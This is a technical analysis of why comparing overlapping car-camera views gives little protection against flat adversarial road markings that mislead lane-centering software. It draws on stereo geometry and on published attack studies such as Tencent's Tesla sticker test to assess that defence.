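# Why overlapping camera views offer little check against road-surface patches

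## Lane-keeping cameras, road-surface patches and what it means to compare views

Lane centering is a driver-assistance function that steers a car to keep it in the middle of the detected lane. It gets most of its information about the road from cameras, and cars that offer it often have several whose views overlap, meaning that two or more cover the same stretch of road at once. A road-surface patch is a flat printed or painted marking whose pattern makes a lane detector report the wrong lane. Researchers have misled lane-centering software with such patches in simulation and in small-scale physical tests. Overlapping views offer little check against these patches, although one might expect a second camera, looking from a little to the side, to expose a marking that deceives the first.

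Comparing overlapping camera views offers little protection against a flat marking on a real road, because the marking exists and every camera with a view of it records it correctly. The software behind each camera may or may not derive the same wrong lane from it, depending on the patch, the cameras and the software.

### From the camera image to the steering wheel

Lane centering shares much of its hardware with two older functions, lane departure warning and lane keep assist. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) explain in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, that lane departure warning only alerts the driver as the car nears the edge of its lane. Lane keep assist steers, but only near the edge. Lane centering steers continuously, so even a small error in the detected lane affects the steering.

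*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes how a typical lane-keeping system turns camera images into steering. A front camera delivers a stream of images, and the software crops each one to the road ahead. A neural network (a program trained on labelled examples) uses the crop to locate points on the lane lines, and a further step fits smooth curves through those points. The control software then lays out a desired path, typically midway between the left and right curves, and computes the steering angle that will bring the car onto it. The steering system carries out the command, within limits on how fast the angle may change.

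Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, sort lane-detection networks into four families by how they find the lines. The first labels every pixel as lane line or background. The second picks the one pixel in each row of the image where a line crosses it. The third outputs the coefficients of a curve directly, which needs so little computation that OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, can run it on a device much like a smartphone. The fourth starts from straight candidate lines and estimates how far the real line deviates sideways from each. None of these methods checks whether a road authority painted the line. They detect what looks like a lane line, given their training images.

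An error in the detected lane lines affects steering by moving the midpoint between them. Suppose a lane is 3.6 m wide and positions are measured sideways from its middle, so the left line is at −1.8 m and the right line is at +1.8 m. The midpoint is 0, and the car holds its course. If the network places the right line a metre too far out, at +2.8 m, the midpoint moves to +0.5 m. If it shifts both lines a metre to the right, the midpoint moves to +1 m, but the detected lane keeps its normal width. A check on lane width would therefore catch the first error but miss the second.

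A single bad image barely moves the car. On the vehicles that Sato and colleagues considered, the steering angle could change by at most 0.25° in each 10-millisecond control step, or 1.25° before the next camera image arrived. At 45 mph (about 72 km/h), that moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 mm. The system therefore has to keep detecting a wrong lane over many images, taken from changing distances, before the car is in danger. Sato and Chen count an attack on a highway as successful when it pushes the car more than 0.735 m off course within 2.5 seconds. A car in the middle of a 3.6 m lane touches the line after moving that distance, and 2.5 seconds is an average driver's reaction time.

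A pattern on the road enters this chain at the start, as light falling on the camera's sensor. The camera records a marking that is really there, the network processes it as it was trained to, and the controller accurately follows the resulting path. Every component works as designed, so diagnostic software that looks for broken parts finds none. The analysis by Becker and colleagues also excludes such cases, because it follows ISO 26262, the industry standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, and so covers only malfunctioning electronics. They leave incorrect perception of the surroundings to a separate kind of analysis.

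Adding another function that relies on the same detector does not help either. Sato and colleagues drove a Toyota Camry running OpenPilot ten times while injecting a simulated attack at the lane detector's output. The lane departure warning never triggered, because it uses the lane reported by the same detector.

### Adversarial examples, in an image and on a road

The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, essentially defines an adversarial example as an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a trained model gives a wrong answer, although the input still closely resembles the original. A network computes its answer from pixel values through a long chain of arithmetic, and working backwards through that chain shows how the answer would shift if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. An attacker with a copy of the network can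 repeatedly adjust all the pixels in the direction that pushes the answer towards an error. Each adjustment is tiny, but thousands of them pushing the answer the same way can change it completely. Attackers without a copy can train a substitute and rely on transfer, which means that a pattern made for one network, camera or viewpoint also works on another.

Early research studied changes to digital images, and much work still does. A digital perturbation changes the pixels of a camera image without changing anything on the road, and it can be far too faint for a person to notice. To use one against a moving car, however, an attacker needs a way to tamper with the image between the sensor and the network.

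Physical versions do not need that access. NIST's examples include printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that mislead a classifier of road signs. Such patterns must work despite changes in distance, angle and light and the limits of the camera, so they are usually plain to see, but passers-by attach no importance to them. Road-surface patches are attacks of this kind, and some related attacks need no fine-tuned pattern. Researchers at Tencent, the Chinese technology company, got a Tesla to follow a false lane made of white stickers on a stretch of road without lane lines. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that shadows, tire marks and lane lines projected from drones have also misled lane detection.

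An adversarial patch can mislead the network without making the car drive unsafely. According to *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), only some adversarial patches cause wrong predictions that lead to unsafe driving. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks with misdetection rates above 70% could fail to change the behaviour of a complete driving system, which includes tracking, planning and control. Conversely, Sato and Chen found that the lane detector with the best accuracy scores under attack could steer worst in simulated driving. A defender who compares cameras should therefore care more about disagreements that would change how the car drives than about how many pixels differ.

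### What agreement between two cameras can establish

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack detector for cars in CARLA, a driving simulator, based on the premise that adversarial perturbations often break the consistency between sensors. The detector condenses the left, centre and right camera images into short lists of numbers. One module then relates the three cameras to each other, and another relates the present moment to the one before. The detector then labels the situation as normal driving or one of three known attacks.

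The detector outperformed earlier ones in the paper's tests, but the three attacks tested all corrupt the image after the light has left the road. One blurs the image by disturbing the camera's stabilizer with sound, another distorts it with electromagnetic interference, and the third adds ghost objects to the digital image. Nothing on the road would make the camera views match under these attacks, whereas a painted marking is on the road itself, so overlapping cameras can all see it and their views can agree. There is also some doubt about how much the comparison between cameras contributed, since a detector trained on labelled examples of blur can learn to recognize it from a single image.

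In Duke University's *WARNING*, an article about false signals fed to lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), the doctoral researcher Spencer Hallyburton calls stereo cameras the more likely basis for a reliable consistency check. He adds that no software has been validated well enough to decide whether lidar and camera data are consistent, or what to do if they are not. That comparison is between two different kinds of sensor, which have much less in common than two cameras do.

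Suppose two people walk past a forged "road closed" sign from opposite directions, and a police officer questions them separately. If their descriptions match down to the lettering, she has good evidence that the sign was there and that neither witness imagined it. If only one of them had reported a sign, she would have reason to doubt that person's eyesight or memory. But she can't tell from their agreement who put the sign up or whether it is genuine, because both witnesses accurately described the same forgery.

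The officer could also ask what each witness did next. Both may have turned back, or one may have noticed that the sign lacked the council's crest and walked on. In the second case, their descriptions would match but their conclusions would differ. Any comparison of cameras should likewise separate what each view shows from what is concluded from it.

An image check tests whether the pixels in two camera views agree, without using a lane detector. The software maps one camera's image onto the other's and compares the two. For a flat road, it uses the ground-plane mapping, a formula that gives where a point on the road seen by one camera must appear in the other.

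An output check detects lanes separately in each camera's image, then compares the two resulting lanes in a common set of road coordinates to see whether they agree. If a car merges its camera images inside one network and outputs a single lane, the check has nothing to compare, however many cameras the car has. Separate detectors don't guarantee protection either. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems*, Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues (2023) ran one object detector per camera on three cameras in a laboratory and concluded that such a setup offers no inherent protection.

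The two checks respond differently to the same event:

| What happens | Image check | Output check |
|---|---|---|
| Both cameras see genuine lane lines | Images agree | Lanes agree |
| A digital perturbation alters one camera's image | Images disagree, if the change exceeds ordinary differences between cameras | Lanes disagree, if the perturbation moves the detected lane |
| A patch misleads the network behind one camera only | Images agree | Lanes disagree |
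| A patch misleads the networks behind both cameras in the same way | Images agree | Lanes agree, on the wrong lane |

The condition in the second row is realistic. Sahu and colleagues capped their ghost-object attack at a change of 4 or 8 units per pixel, and two cameras with slightly different exposure can easily differ by as much in normal use. A faint digital perturbation may therefore pass an image check and still show up in the detected lanes. Against a patch, the image check gives no protection in either row, so the only protection is the chance that one of the networks gets the lane right.

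The main difficulty appears in the top and bottom rows of the table, where both checks give the same result for a true lane and for a false lane that has misled both networks. Adjusting the thresholds cannot separate these cases, because the comparison contains no information about which markings are legitimate. That information has to come from another source, and Sato and colleagues suggest lidar and high-definition maps, which record where lanes run, as defences. A map made beforehand does not change when someone lays a marking on the asphalt. However, they acknowledge that if a car slightly misjudges its position, its detected lane will disagree with the map even when nobody has altered the road.

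The output check also produces false alarms. Low sun can blind one camera, or a passing truck can hide the line from it, so the two cameras' results differ without any attack. Disagreement between the detected lanes is evidence that at least one is wrong, but it doesn't identify which one or indicate an attack.

### Who needs the answer, and the order of work

A system designer has to decide whether comparing views is worth the processing time, and what the car should do when the comparison fails, a question Hallyburton calls unsettled. A safety assessor has to decide how much credit to give the comparison. Becker and colleagues distinguish similar from dissimilar redundancy. Two cameras of the same make feeding copies of the same network are similar redundancy. They protect the car against a dead sensor or a loose cable, because both cameras seldom fail at once, but they protect it poorly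 against a pattern that exploits what the two copies share. A buyer who hears that more cameras mean more safety can ask the seller which cameras see the same road ahead and whether any software compares what they report.

The technical sections also begin with whether any software compares the views, because overlapping cameras offer no protection if it doesn't. The next section covers what two cameras must record when a marking is flat. After that comes the evidence on whether a patch that works on one camera also works on another, including more direct tests with several cameras. Stereo depth is treated separately because it measures height and many people expect it to reveal a patch. The final sections build on these results to list what comparing views does catch and to design an alarm based on disagreement between lanes.

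Any such alarm needs testing against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the check and designs the patch to pass it. NIST warns that the field has a history of publishing defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

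## Find out which cameras see the same road and whether anything compares them

Before counting a car's overlapping cameras as a safeguard, an assessor has to find out which of them see the stretch of road that the lane detector uses. Owner's manuals usually list where the cameras sit, and simple arithmetic then gives a fair estimate of how much road they share and how sharply they see it. To learn what the software does with the images, the assessor needs the source code, an answer from the manufacturer or an experiment on the car.

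### How much road two cameras share

A pinhole model of each camera is good enough for an estimate. An object *w* metres wide and *Z* metres away covers *F* × *w* / *Z* pixels, where *F* is the focal length in pixels. A longer focal length makes objects larger in the image but narrows the view. With a forward camera 1.3 m above the road, an image 1,280 pixels wide and 960 high, and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a lane line 15 cm wide covers 5 pixels at 30 m and 2.5 pixels at 60 m. The image loses detail along the road sooner, because the camera views the surface at a shallow angle. One row of pixels covers about *Z*² / (*F* × *h*) metres of road, where *h* is the camera's height. For this camera, that is 0.7 m at 30 m and 2.8 m at 60 m.

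A stereo pair consists of two similar cameras that face the same way, set apart by a distance called the baseline. Hitachi Astemo, a car-parts supplier, lists one with a baseline of 160 mm and a detection distance of 120 m. *Development of Image Sensing Technology for Automotive Field*, a Panasonic paper, describes a prototype the size of a rear-view mirror with a baseline of 12 cm. Each camera sees a strip along its outer edge, as wide as the baseline, that the other misses, so the two share nearly all the road they see.

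Many cars instead carry forward cameras of different focal lengths side by side, a few centimetres apart. Their views overlap only where the narrower lens can see. A telephoto camera with twice the focal length of the example above sees both lines of a 3.6 m lane only from about 6 m onwards. Beyond that, both cameras see the whole lane, but the ordinary camera's coarser image limits how finely the two views can be compared. Pairing the ordinary camera with a wide-angle one gives more overlap but a coarser comparison. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes a fisheye camera that covers 120°. Spread over 1,280 pixels, that is about 11 pixels per degree, so a lane line 30 m away is about 3 pixels wide.

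Side cameras sit much further from the forward ones, roughly 1 to 1.5 m for a camera in a door pillar. If the inner edge of its view runs parallel to the car, a camera on the left pillar sees the left lane line but not the right one. If that edge points 10° inwards, the camera sees the right line from about 15 m ahead. Astemo's *3D sensing technology contributing to the evolution of autonomous driving* proposes using front, side and rear cameras as stereo pairs to measure distance all around the car, so Astemo evidently considers such overlaps wide enough to use.

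Surround-view cameras, which carmakers fit low on the body for parking, have very wide lenses. One in the front bumper sees the same road as the windshield cameras starting a few metres ahead, where the hood no longer blocks their view. At a height of 0.6 m, it sees that road at a grazing angle.

The table uses the same arithmetic for all of them, assuming images 1,280 pixels wide, a 90° lens for the pillar camera and a 180° lens for the bumper camera. The baselines outside the stereo row are estimates based on the usual mounting positions.

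| Camera pair | Baseline | Shared road | 15 cm line at 30 m, in the coarser image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereo pair | 12–16 cm | Nearly the whole view | 5 pixels |
| Ordinary and telephoto | A few centimetres | The telephoto view, from about 6 m | 5 pixels |
| Ordinary and wide-angle | A few centimetres | The ordinary camera's whole view | 3 pixels |
| Windshield and door pillar | 1–1.5 m | One lane line, or both from about 15 m | 4 pixels |
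| Windshield and front bumper | About 2 m | From a few metres ahead | 2 pixels |

All of these cameras capture enough lateral detail to compare lane positions. At 30 m, one pixel covers 3 cm of road width in the ordinary forward camera and 7 cm in the bumper camera, both much smaller than the 0.735 m that Sato and Chen count as a successful attack. However, the bumper camera may not detect a line only 2 pixels wide, and one of its pixel rows covers 3.7 m of road at that distance. At 10 m a row covers 0.4 m, so the bumper camera is more useful for checking the road just in front of the car.

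### Three production layouts

Tesla's *Cameras*, an undated page of the Model Y owner's manual, lists two cameras on the windshield above the mirror, one on the front bumper, one in each door pillar, one on each front fender and one above the rear licence plate. The fender cameras show the driver's blind spot and the rear camera faces backward, so the other five could see some of the road ahead. Earlier cars had three windshield cameras. Not Tesla App's *Tesla's cameras around placed strategically around the vehicle*, an article on a trade site, dates the switch to two cameras to 2023, when Tesla began fitting its fourth generation of hardware. It also attributes to Tesla a range of 150 m for the main lens of the older set and 250 m for the telephoto lens, so their views of the road could be compared only out to about 150 m.

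The manual does not give the distance between the cameras, their focal lengths or their resolution, and it does not identify which camera is used to detect the lane. It does describe a drive, typically 20 to 25 miles (32–40 km), during which the cameras calibrate themselves on clearly visible lane markings. Any comparison of views would depend on that calibration. The touchscreen also shows a message when a camera is blocked. Tesla does not explain how the software detects this, but it could do so from that camera's image alone, without comparing views.

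The comma four, released in 2025, is a windshield-mounted device that runs OpenPilot. It has three 1080p cameras. Two of them together cover 360°, so one must face the road and the other the cabin. The third has a narrow view for distant objects, which means two of the three see the road ahead. All three fit within the outline of a display 1.9 inches (4.8 cm) across the diagonal, so the two road cameras are less than 5 cm apart. The product description does not give the focal lengths or explain how the software combines the two road images. Because OpenPilot is open source, an assessor can read the code to find out how it combines them.

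Subaru's EyeSight is a stereo system. According to Subaru's *EyeSight® Driver Assist Technology*, every Subaru has two colour cameras near the rear-view mirror, and EyeSight includes lane centering. MarkLines' *Subaru's new-generation EyeSight* reports that the version in the Levorg of October 2020 roughly doubled the viewing angle. Subaru (2022) announced a third, wide-angle camera for one version of the 2023 Outback, to add coverage by recognizing what lies outside the stereo pair's view. These documents give no baseline, and the Hitachi Astemo figure above is for a supplier's product that may differ from Subaru's.

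EyeSight is the only one of the three systems whose published descriptions include a comparison of overlapping images. *Image Recognition for On-Board Cameras and Distance Measurement Using Stereo Camera* (Shima, Matono and colleagues, 2012) describes how Subaru's cameras did this at the time. The software divided the right image, 512 by 128 pixels, into blocks of 4 by 2 pixels, searched the left image for the best match to each block, and calculated distance from the sideways shift between the two. The purpose of the comparison was to measure distance, and the software treated a good match as a successful measurement.

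Patent documents suggest how such a system detects lane lines, although a patent does not prove what production cars run. *White Road Line Recognition Device for Vehicle* (Tamura, 2011), an application from Subaru's predecessor company, describes finding the line from changes in brightness within a region of one image. A granted patent with the same title describes an earlier method that uses the image pair to identify road-surface pixels, then looks for bright ones among them. *Lane-Line Recognizing Apparatus for Vehicle* (Tsukagoshi and Hajika, 2022), a later Subaru application, also starts from changes in brightness. If a production car works this way, the second camera helps to locate the road, and a flat patch passes that step because it lies on the road. None of these documents describes a second check on where the lane is.

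### One lane estimate or two

Lane-detection software can use overlapping images in three ways. It can detect the lane from one camera and use the others for different tasks, compute a separate lane from each camera, or feed all the images to one network that outputs a single lane. Such a network often builds a bird's-eye view, a map of the road from above divided into cells. For each cell, it merges what every camera recorded at that spot into one set of numbers, then works out the lanes from the merged map.

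Suppose the middle of the true lane is at 0 m, and a patch makes the network behind camera A place it at +0.8 m while camera B's network still gets it right. A car that takes its lane from A alone steers towards +0.8 m, and its software has no other estimate to compare with. A car that estimates the lane separately from each camera can compare the two positions and could use the 0.8 m difference to trigger an alarm.

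As the introduction noted, a fused network leaves no separate estimates to compare. If it gave both cameras equal weight, it would output +0.4 m, just as it would on an unaltered road where the lane really is 0.4 m to the right and both cameras agree. Real networks combine images in more complicated ways than averaging, and the result may be anywhere, including on the correct lane if the network relies on camera B. Wherever the result falls, it doesn't show that the cameras disagreed.

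Training can strengthen this effect. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2025), a survey from the robotaxi company Zoox, lists robustness to partial sensor failure among the properties a perception model needs. Designers want a network to keep its lane estimate steady when one camera is faulty, but the same steadiness would hide a conflict between cameras unless they add an output that reports it. A later section covers attacks on bird's-eye-view networks, which show how often the merged result goes wrong.

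Software can also lose the separate estimates by averaging them too early. Many systems smooth the lane estimate over time and combine several sources into one path before steering. An assessor should therefore ask whether the software compares the estimates before combining them, and whether it records the difference.

### Tencent's road stickers and the Tesla's three front cameras

The best-documented road test on a production car with overlapping cameras is the sticker attack by Tencent's Keen Security Lab. The lab first reported it in 2019, and Jing, Tang and colleagues gave a fuller account in *Too Good to Be Safe* at the USENIX Security conference in 2021. The car was a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software 2018.6.1. It had three front cameras, which the researchers call fisheye, main and narrow.

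To find out which camera supplied the lane, the team parked the car in front of a clear lane line and covered the cameras in different combinations while reading the lane detector's output from the memory of the car's graphics processor. Lane pixels appeared only while the main camera was uncovered, and uncovering either or both of the other cameras did not change the output. Jing and colleagues concluded that lane detection used the main camera alone. According to the 2019 report, the fisheye camera did little beyond detecting rain for the wipers.

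The 2019 report complicates this slightly, because it labels its diagram of the lane-detection network as belonging to both the main and the narrow camera. Both accounts could be right if Tesla ran the same type of network on each camera's image but the car used only the main camera's lane. In that case, the car would have had separate lane estimates and lacked only a comparison between them. But this is an inference, and the lab warned that its reverse engineering might not reflect Tesla's design.

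The markings were small white stickers on the road, which the researchers developed using images from the car's own camera, without access to the network's inner workings. In the main driving test, the car approached a crossroads, where the painted lines stop, with automatic steering on and an average speed above 40 km/h. The software detected the stickers as a lane line, and the car moved 5.1 m off its course and continued in the oncoming lane without anyone touching the controls. The deviation was about seven times Sato and Chen's threshold.

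The lab had also tried to make the detector miss a real lane line, but succeeded only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. The researchers suspect that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly hidden lines. The ability to recognize a worn line from a few fragments helps the detector on bad roads, but it also lets a few stickers pass for a lane.

The result comes from only one car running 2018 software, and Tesla has since changed both its cameras and its computers. Jing and colleagues don't report how many times they tried the attack at the crossroads, so its success rate there is unknown. The location also mattered, because the crossroads had no continuous painted line for the software to follow instead of the false one. They argue that a driver could not have intervened, since the car needed only 0.918 seconds to move the 5.1 m and drivers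 take 1.20 to 1.35 seconds to react. That time is hard to believe, because from a straight course it would require a steady sideways acceleration of about 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road.

Tesla told Jing and colleagues that the attack could change the car's behaviour and stressed that drivers must keep paying full attention. It mentioned no plan for a fix. After the first publication, InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane* reported that Tesla did not consider the scenario "realistic".

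The test is evidence only that the car did not use the overlap between its cameras. Three cameras could see the road ahead, but one supplied the lane, and the researchers found no sign that the other two affected it. They did not test a comparison between cameras, and nobody reported what lane the same network would have found in the narrow camera's image, so the result cannot show whether a comparison would have worked. The defences that Jing and colleagues propose include rejecting lines of abnormal size, consulting radar or GPS, and warning the driver, but not comparing the front cameras with one another.

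Their covering experiment is still useful to an assessor because it needs only a parked car and some way to read the detected lane. If the lane stays the same with a camera covered, that camera probably does not contribute to it. If the lane changes, the camera contributes, but the assessor still can't tell whether the software fuses the images or combines separate estimates. On a current Tesla the experiment may end early, since the manual warns that a blocked camera can make self-driving features unavailable. The assessor then has to ask the manufacturer.

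## Work out what two cameras see when the marking is flat

Even if a car's software compares overlapping images, an assessor still has to work out what the comparison could reveal about a patch. For a flat marking, the ground-plane mapping largely determines this, because it depends only on the cameras and their placement relative to the road, not on the colour of the surface.

### The ground-plane mapping

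The coordinates of a point *P* = (*X*, *Y*, *Z*) are its distances in metres to the right, downwards and forwards from the centre of the first camera. In the second camera's axes, the same point has the coordinates *P*′ = *RP* + *t*. Here *R* is the 3 by 3 rotation matrix that accounts for the two cameras facing in different directions, and *t* is the position of the first camera in the second camera's axes.

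Let *n* be an arrow of length 1 at right angles to the road, pointing up towards the cameras, and let *d* be the height of the first camera above the road. If the road is a flat plane, every point *P* on it satisfies *n*ᵀ*P* + *d* = 0, where *n*ᵀ*P* means multiplying the matching coordinates of *n* and *P* and adding the results. For a level camera 1.4 m above a level road, *n* is (0, −1, 0) and *d* is 1.4, so the equation reduces to *Y* = 1.4, meaning that every road point lies 1.4 m below the camera.

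Rearranging the plane equation gives −*n*ᵀ*P*/*d* = 1, so for road points we can multiply *t* by −*n*ᵀ*P*/*d* without changing it, which gives *P*′ = *RP* − *t*(*n*ᵀ*P*)/*d* = (*R* − *t n*ᵀ/*d*)*P*. This step matters because a pixel fixes only a direction. Every point along one line of sight lands at the same place in the image, as Fan, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Computer Stereo Vision for Autonomous Driving*. The plane supplies the missing distance, since a line of sight that slopes downwards meets the road at only one point.

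The remaining step is to pass from metres to pixels. A matrix *K* holds the first camera's focal length in pixels and the position of its image centre, and *K*′ holds the same for the second camera. With a pixel written as *p* = (*x*, *y*, 1), the ground-plane mapping is

*p*′ = *Hp*, where *H* = *K*′(*R* − *t n*ᵀ/*d*)*K*⁻¹,

and the three numbers that come out need dividing by the third to give the pixel in the second image. Mathematicians call *H* a homography.

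The minus sign depends on *n* pointing up. *Road Surface 3D Reconstruction Based on Dense Subpixel Disparity Map Estimation* (Fan, Ai and Dahnoun, 2018) and *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) both use this convention. *Some Aspects of Geometric Computer Vision for Analysing Dynamical Scenes* (2019) writes the plane as *n*ᵀ*P* = *d*, so *n* points down at the road and the minus would become a plus. Combining the normal from one convention with the formula from the other gives a predicted shift of the right size in the wrong direction.

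The formula also assumes an ideal pinhole camera. Real lenses make straight lines look curved, so the software must first correct the images, typically with a few coefficients that engineers estimate from photographs of a checkerboard. The pinhole model suits fields of view up to about 90°, according to *Fisheye Stereo Vision* (Jiang, Holzel and colleagues, 2026). In a fisheye lens, a point's distance from the image centre grows in proportion to its angle from the lens's axis, so an assessor must convert a fisheye image before using *H*.

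For two identical level cameras side by side, most of the matrix disappears. The rotation does nothing, and *t* is (−*B*, 0, 0) if the second camera sits a baseline *B* to the right of the first. If *x* and *y* count pixels from the image centre, which lies on the horizon, the mapping becomes

*x*′ = *x* − *By*/*h*, *y*′ = *y*,

with *h* for the camera's height. The sideways shift *By*/*h* is the point's disparity, and it grows in proportion to the distance below the horizon. Fan and colleagues use this straight-line relation to align the two images of a road before matching them.

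Other camera pairs need the full formula. Suppose the second camera is in the front bumper, 0.8 m lower and 2 m further forward, with the same focal length of 2,000 pixels. A road point 20 m ahead of the windshield camera is 18 m ahead of the bumper camera and 0.6 m below it. The point appears 140 pixels below the horizon in the first image and 67 in the second. *H* squeezes and stretches the road's image as well as shifting it, but each road pixel still corresponds to exactly one pixel in the other image.

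### Why the pattern drops out of the comparison

The image check takes the difference between the brightness at *p* in the first image and at *Hp* in the second. Both pixels show the same spot on the road, so if that spot reflects light equally toward both cameras, the difference is zero. This holds for bare asphalt, a lane line, an oil stain and a patch, because *H* does not depend on what is painted on the surface.

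Pinggera and colleagues model each camera's reading as the sum of the true signal, a local brightness offset and random noise. After the mapping, the signal is identical in both images, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the differences in offset and noise. A flat adversarial pattern is part of the signal, and the subtraction removes it however elaborately it was optimized.

A busy pattern can even make the road look more convincingly flat. Matching software needs texture, because one piece of plain grey surface looks like the next. The detector in *Lost and Found* reports a decision only where a piece of the image has enough texture for a reliable one. Fan and colleagues measured plastic models of known size, each printed in a single colour. They glued paper printed with a road texture onto the models so that the stereo software could match them, and it then measured the shape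 of the plastic underneath. A patch full of stains would also help the software match the road, which it would measure as flat.

### A stereo pair looking 20 m ahead

An example with assumed but plausible numbers shows how small the exceptions are. Two level cameras have a focal length *F* of 2,000 pixels, a height *h* of 1.4 m and a baseline *B* of 0.3 m. A point on the road at a distance *Z* of 20 m lies *y* = *Fh*/*Z* = 140 pixels below the horizon, and its disparity is *By*/*h* = 0.3 × 140 / 1.4 = 30 pixels.

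A real patch has some thickness. If its top is *e* above the asphalt, the cameras are *h* − *e* above it, and the disparity in the same image row becomes *By*/(*h* − *e*), an increase of about *Bye*/*h*². A patch 3 mm thick adds 0.06 pixels, while an object 5 cm high adds 1.1 pixels.

The prediction also depends on knowing where the horizon is. An error of one pixel in the horizon row, equivalent to a tilt of only 0.03°, changes *y* by one and the predicted disparity by *B*/*h* = 0.21 pixels. That is more than three times the effect of the patch. The table repeats the calculation for a baseline of 5 cm, slightly more than the spacing of the two road cameras in the comma four.

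| At 20 m | Baseline 30 cm | Baseline 5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity of the flat road | 30 pixels | 5 pixels |
| Change from a patch 3 mm thick | 0.06 pixels | 0.01 pixels |
| Change from an object 5 cm high | 1.1 pixels | 0.19 pixels |
| Change from a one-pixel error in the horizon row | 0.21 pixels | 0.04 pixels |
| Height that changes the disparity by 0.1 pixels | 5 mm | 28 mm |

Every change is proportional to the baseline, so moving the cameras from 30 cm apart to 5 cm apart divides each change by six but does not reduce the matching error.

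The size of that error depends on what the software matches. Fan and colleagues' method was off by 0.51 pixels on average on road areas they picked out by hand in KITTI, a public set of driving recordings with measured distances. Jiang and colleagues, who work for a maker of stereo systems, assume 0.2 pixels in their calculations but do not measure it. The best figures come from *Stereoscopic Methods for High-Performance Object Detection and Distance Estimation* (Pinggera, 2018), which compared a dozen matching methods with radar on about 200 vehicles 50 to 160 m away. The spread of the errors ranged from 0.075 to 0.13 pixels. These results are for whole vehicles, and the best methods had already combined many small measurements into one.

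Even the smallest of these errors exceeds the 0.06 pixels that a 3 mm patch would add at 20 m. With the 5 cm baseline, the 5 cm object also adds less than the average error on road areas. Fan and colleagues reached an accuracy of about 3 mm with a 12 cm baseline, but their cameras looked almost straight down from 45 to 65 cm away. They chose that position to keep the distance short, and a windshield camera cannot be placed there.

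The effect of thickness grows in inverse proportion to distance as the car approaches. At 5 m, the 3 mm patch adds 0.26 pixels of disparity with the 30 cm baseline, which careful matching might detect. But if the patch works from further away, the car will already have been receiving a wrong lane by then.

### Engineers used this cancellation to find obstacles

Researchers in the 1990s valued the way flat texture cancelled out because it left only the things a car could hit. The University of Parma built a stereo system called GOLD (Generic Obstacle and Lane Detection) and tested it on an experimental vehicle. *Real-Time Obstacle Detection using Stereo Vision* (Bertozzi, Broggi and Fascioli, 1996) describes how the software turned each camera's image into a view from above, as if everything in it lay on a flat road. The software then subtracted one view from the other, kept the differences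 above a threshold and deleted small specks. A 1991 paper by Mallot and colleagues had already covered the same remapping and its use for detecting obstacles.

A raised object breaks the assumption. The remapping treats the top of a box as road further away, which smears the box away from the camera. Because the two cameras have different lines of sight, the smears lean in different directions, and subtracting one remapped image from the other leaves a recognizable pair of triangles. GOLD searched for these pairs by counting the remaining pixels along lines that fanned out from a point midway between the cameras.

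The University of Parma's page *The GOLD System* defined an obstacle as anything that rises from the road surface, which excludes flat markings. Bertozzi and colleagues report that the system was robust against shadows and different road textures. The geometry predicts this, because a shadow on the road has the same shape in both views from above. For the same reason, comparing the views does not reveal a flat patch. An engineer in 1996 had good reason to ignore flat markings, since a detector that braked for shadows would be useless.

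GOLD, an early car system with overlapping cameras, also detected lanes, but it found the markings in the left image alone (Bertozzi and Broggi, 1998). Lane detection used the second camera only to exclude obstacles. According to the University of Parma's *GOLD* project page, the lane detector ignored areas where the stereo comparison found an obstacle, so that it would not mistake part of the obstacle for a lane marking. A flat patch would have produced no difference between the views, so the lane detector would not have ignored that area.

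*Lost and Found* shows that by 2016 the technique could detect objects 5 cm high at 20 m. Pinggera and colleagues, most of them at the carmaker Daimler, were looking for lost cargo on the road. Their cameras had a baseline of 21 cm and a focal length of 2,300 pixels, close to the example above. At 20 m, with the example's camera height of 1.4 m, an object 5 cm high changes the disparity by 0.9 pixels and a 3 mm patch changes it by 0.05. Pinggera and colleagues also treated objects lower than 5 cm as harmless and left them out of the results. In one example scene, they labelled a flat piece of wood as no hazard.

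Their review of earlier work mentions a detector that learns from images what a road normally looks like and flags anything else. They object that, without depth information, it also reacts to harmless flat objects. That reaction is useful for defending a lane detector against patches, and stereo geometry would remove it. The drawback is that the detector raises an alarm for every stain and repair it has not learned to accept.

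### Changes made to the pixels instead of the road

A digital perturbation need not follow the ground-plane mapping *H*. If it changes the first image by *a*(*p*) and the second by *b*(*p*), the road still cancels after the mapping, but the difference between the images gains the term *b*(*Hp*) − *a*(*p*). This follows from the noise model in *Lost and Found*. Pinggera and colleagues were studying obstacle detection and did not test attacks.

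Suppose an attacker alters each image separately, raising or lowering every pixel by 4 brightness units out of 255 in unrelated patterns. If the random noise in each camera has a standard deviation of 2 units, the mean squared difference between the mapped images is 8 without the attack and 40 with it. An exposure difference between the cameras can also amount to several units, but it varies smoothly across the image, so subtracting the average brightness of each small block removes most of it and leaves the fine-grained perturbation. In practice the attack increases the difference by less, because *Hp* usually falls between pixels and the software has to blend the neighbouring ones, which smooths out some of the perturbation.

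Copying one perturbation into both images at the same pixel positions does not help the attacker either. With no sideways shift between them, the copies have zero disparity, like something infinitely far away. The road at 20 m has a disparity of 30 pixels, so the two copies would land on different parts of the road.

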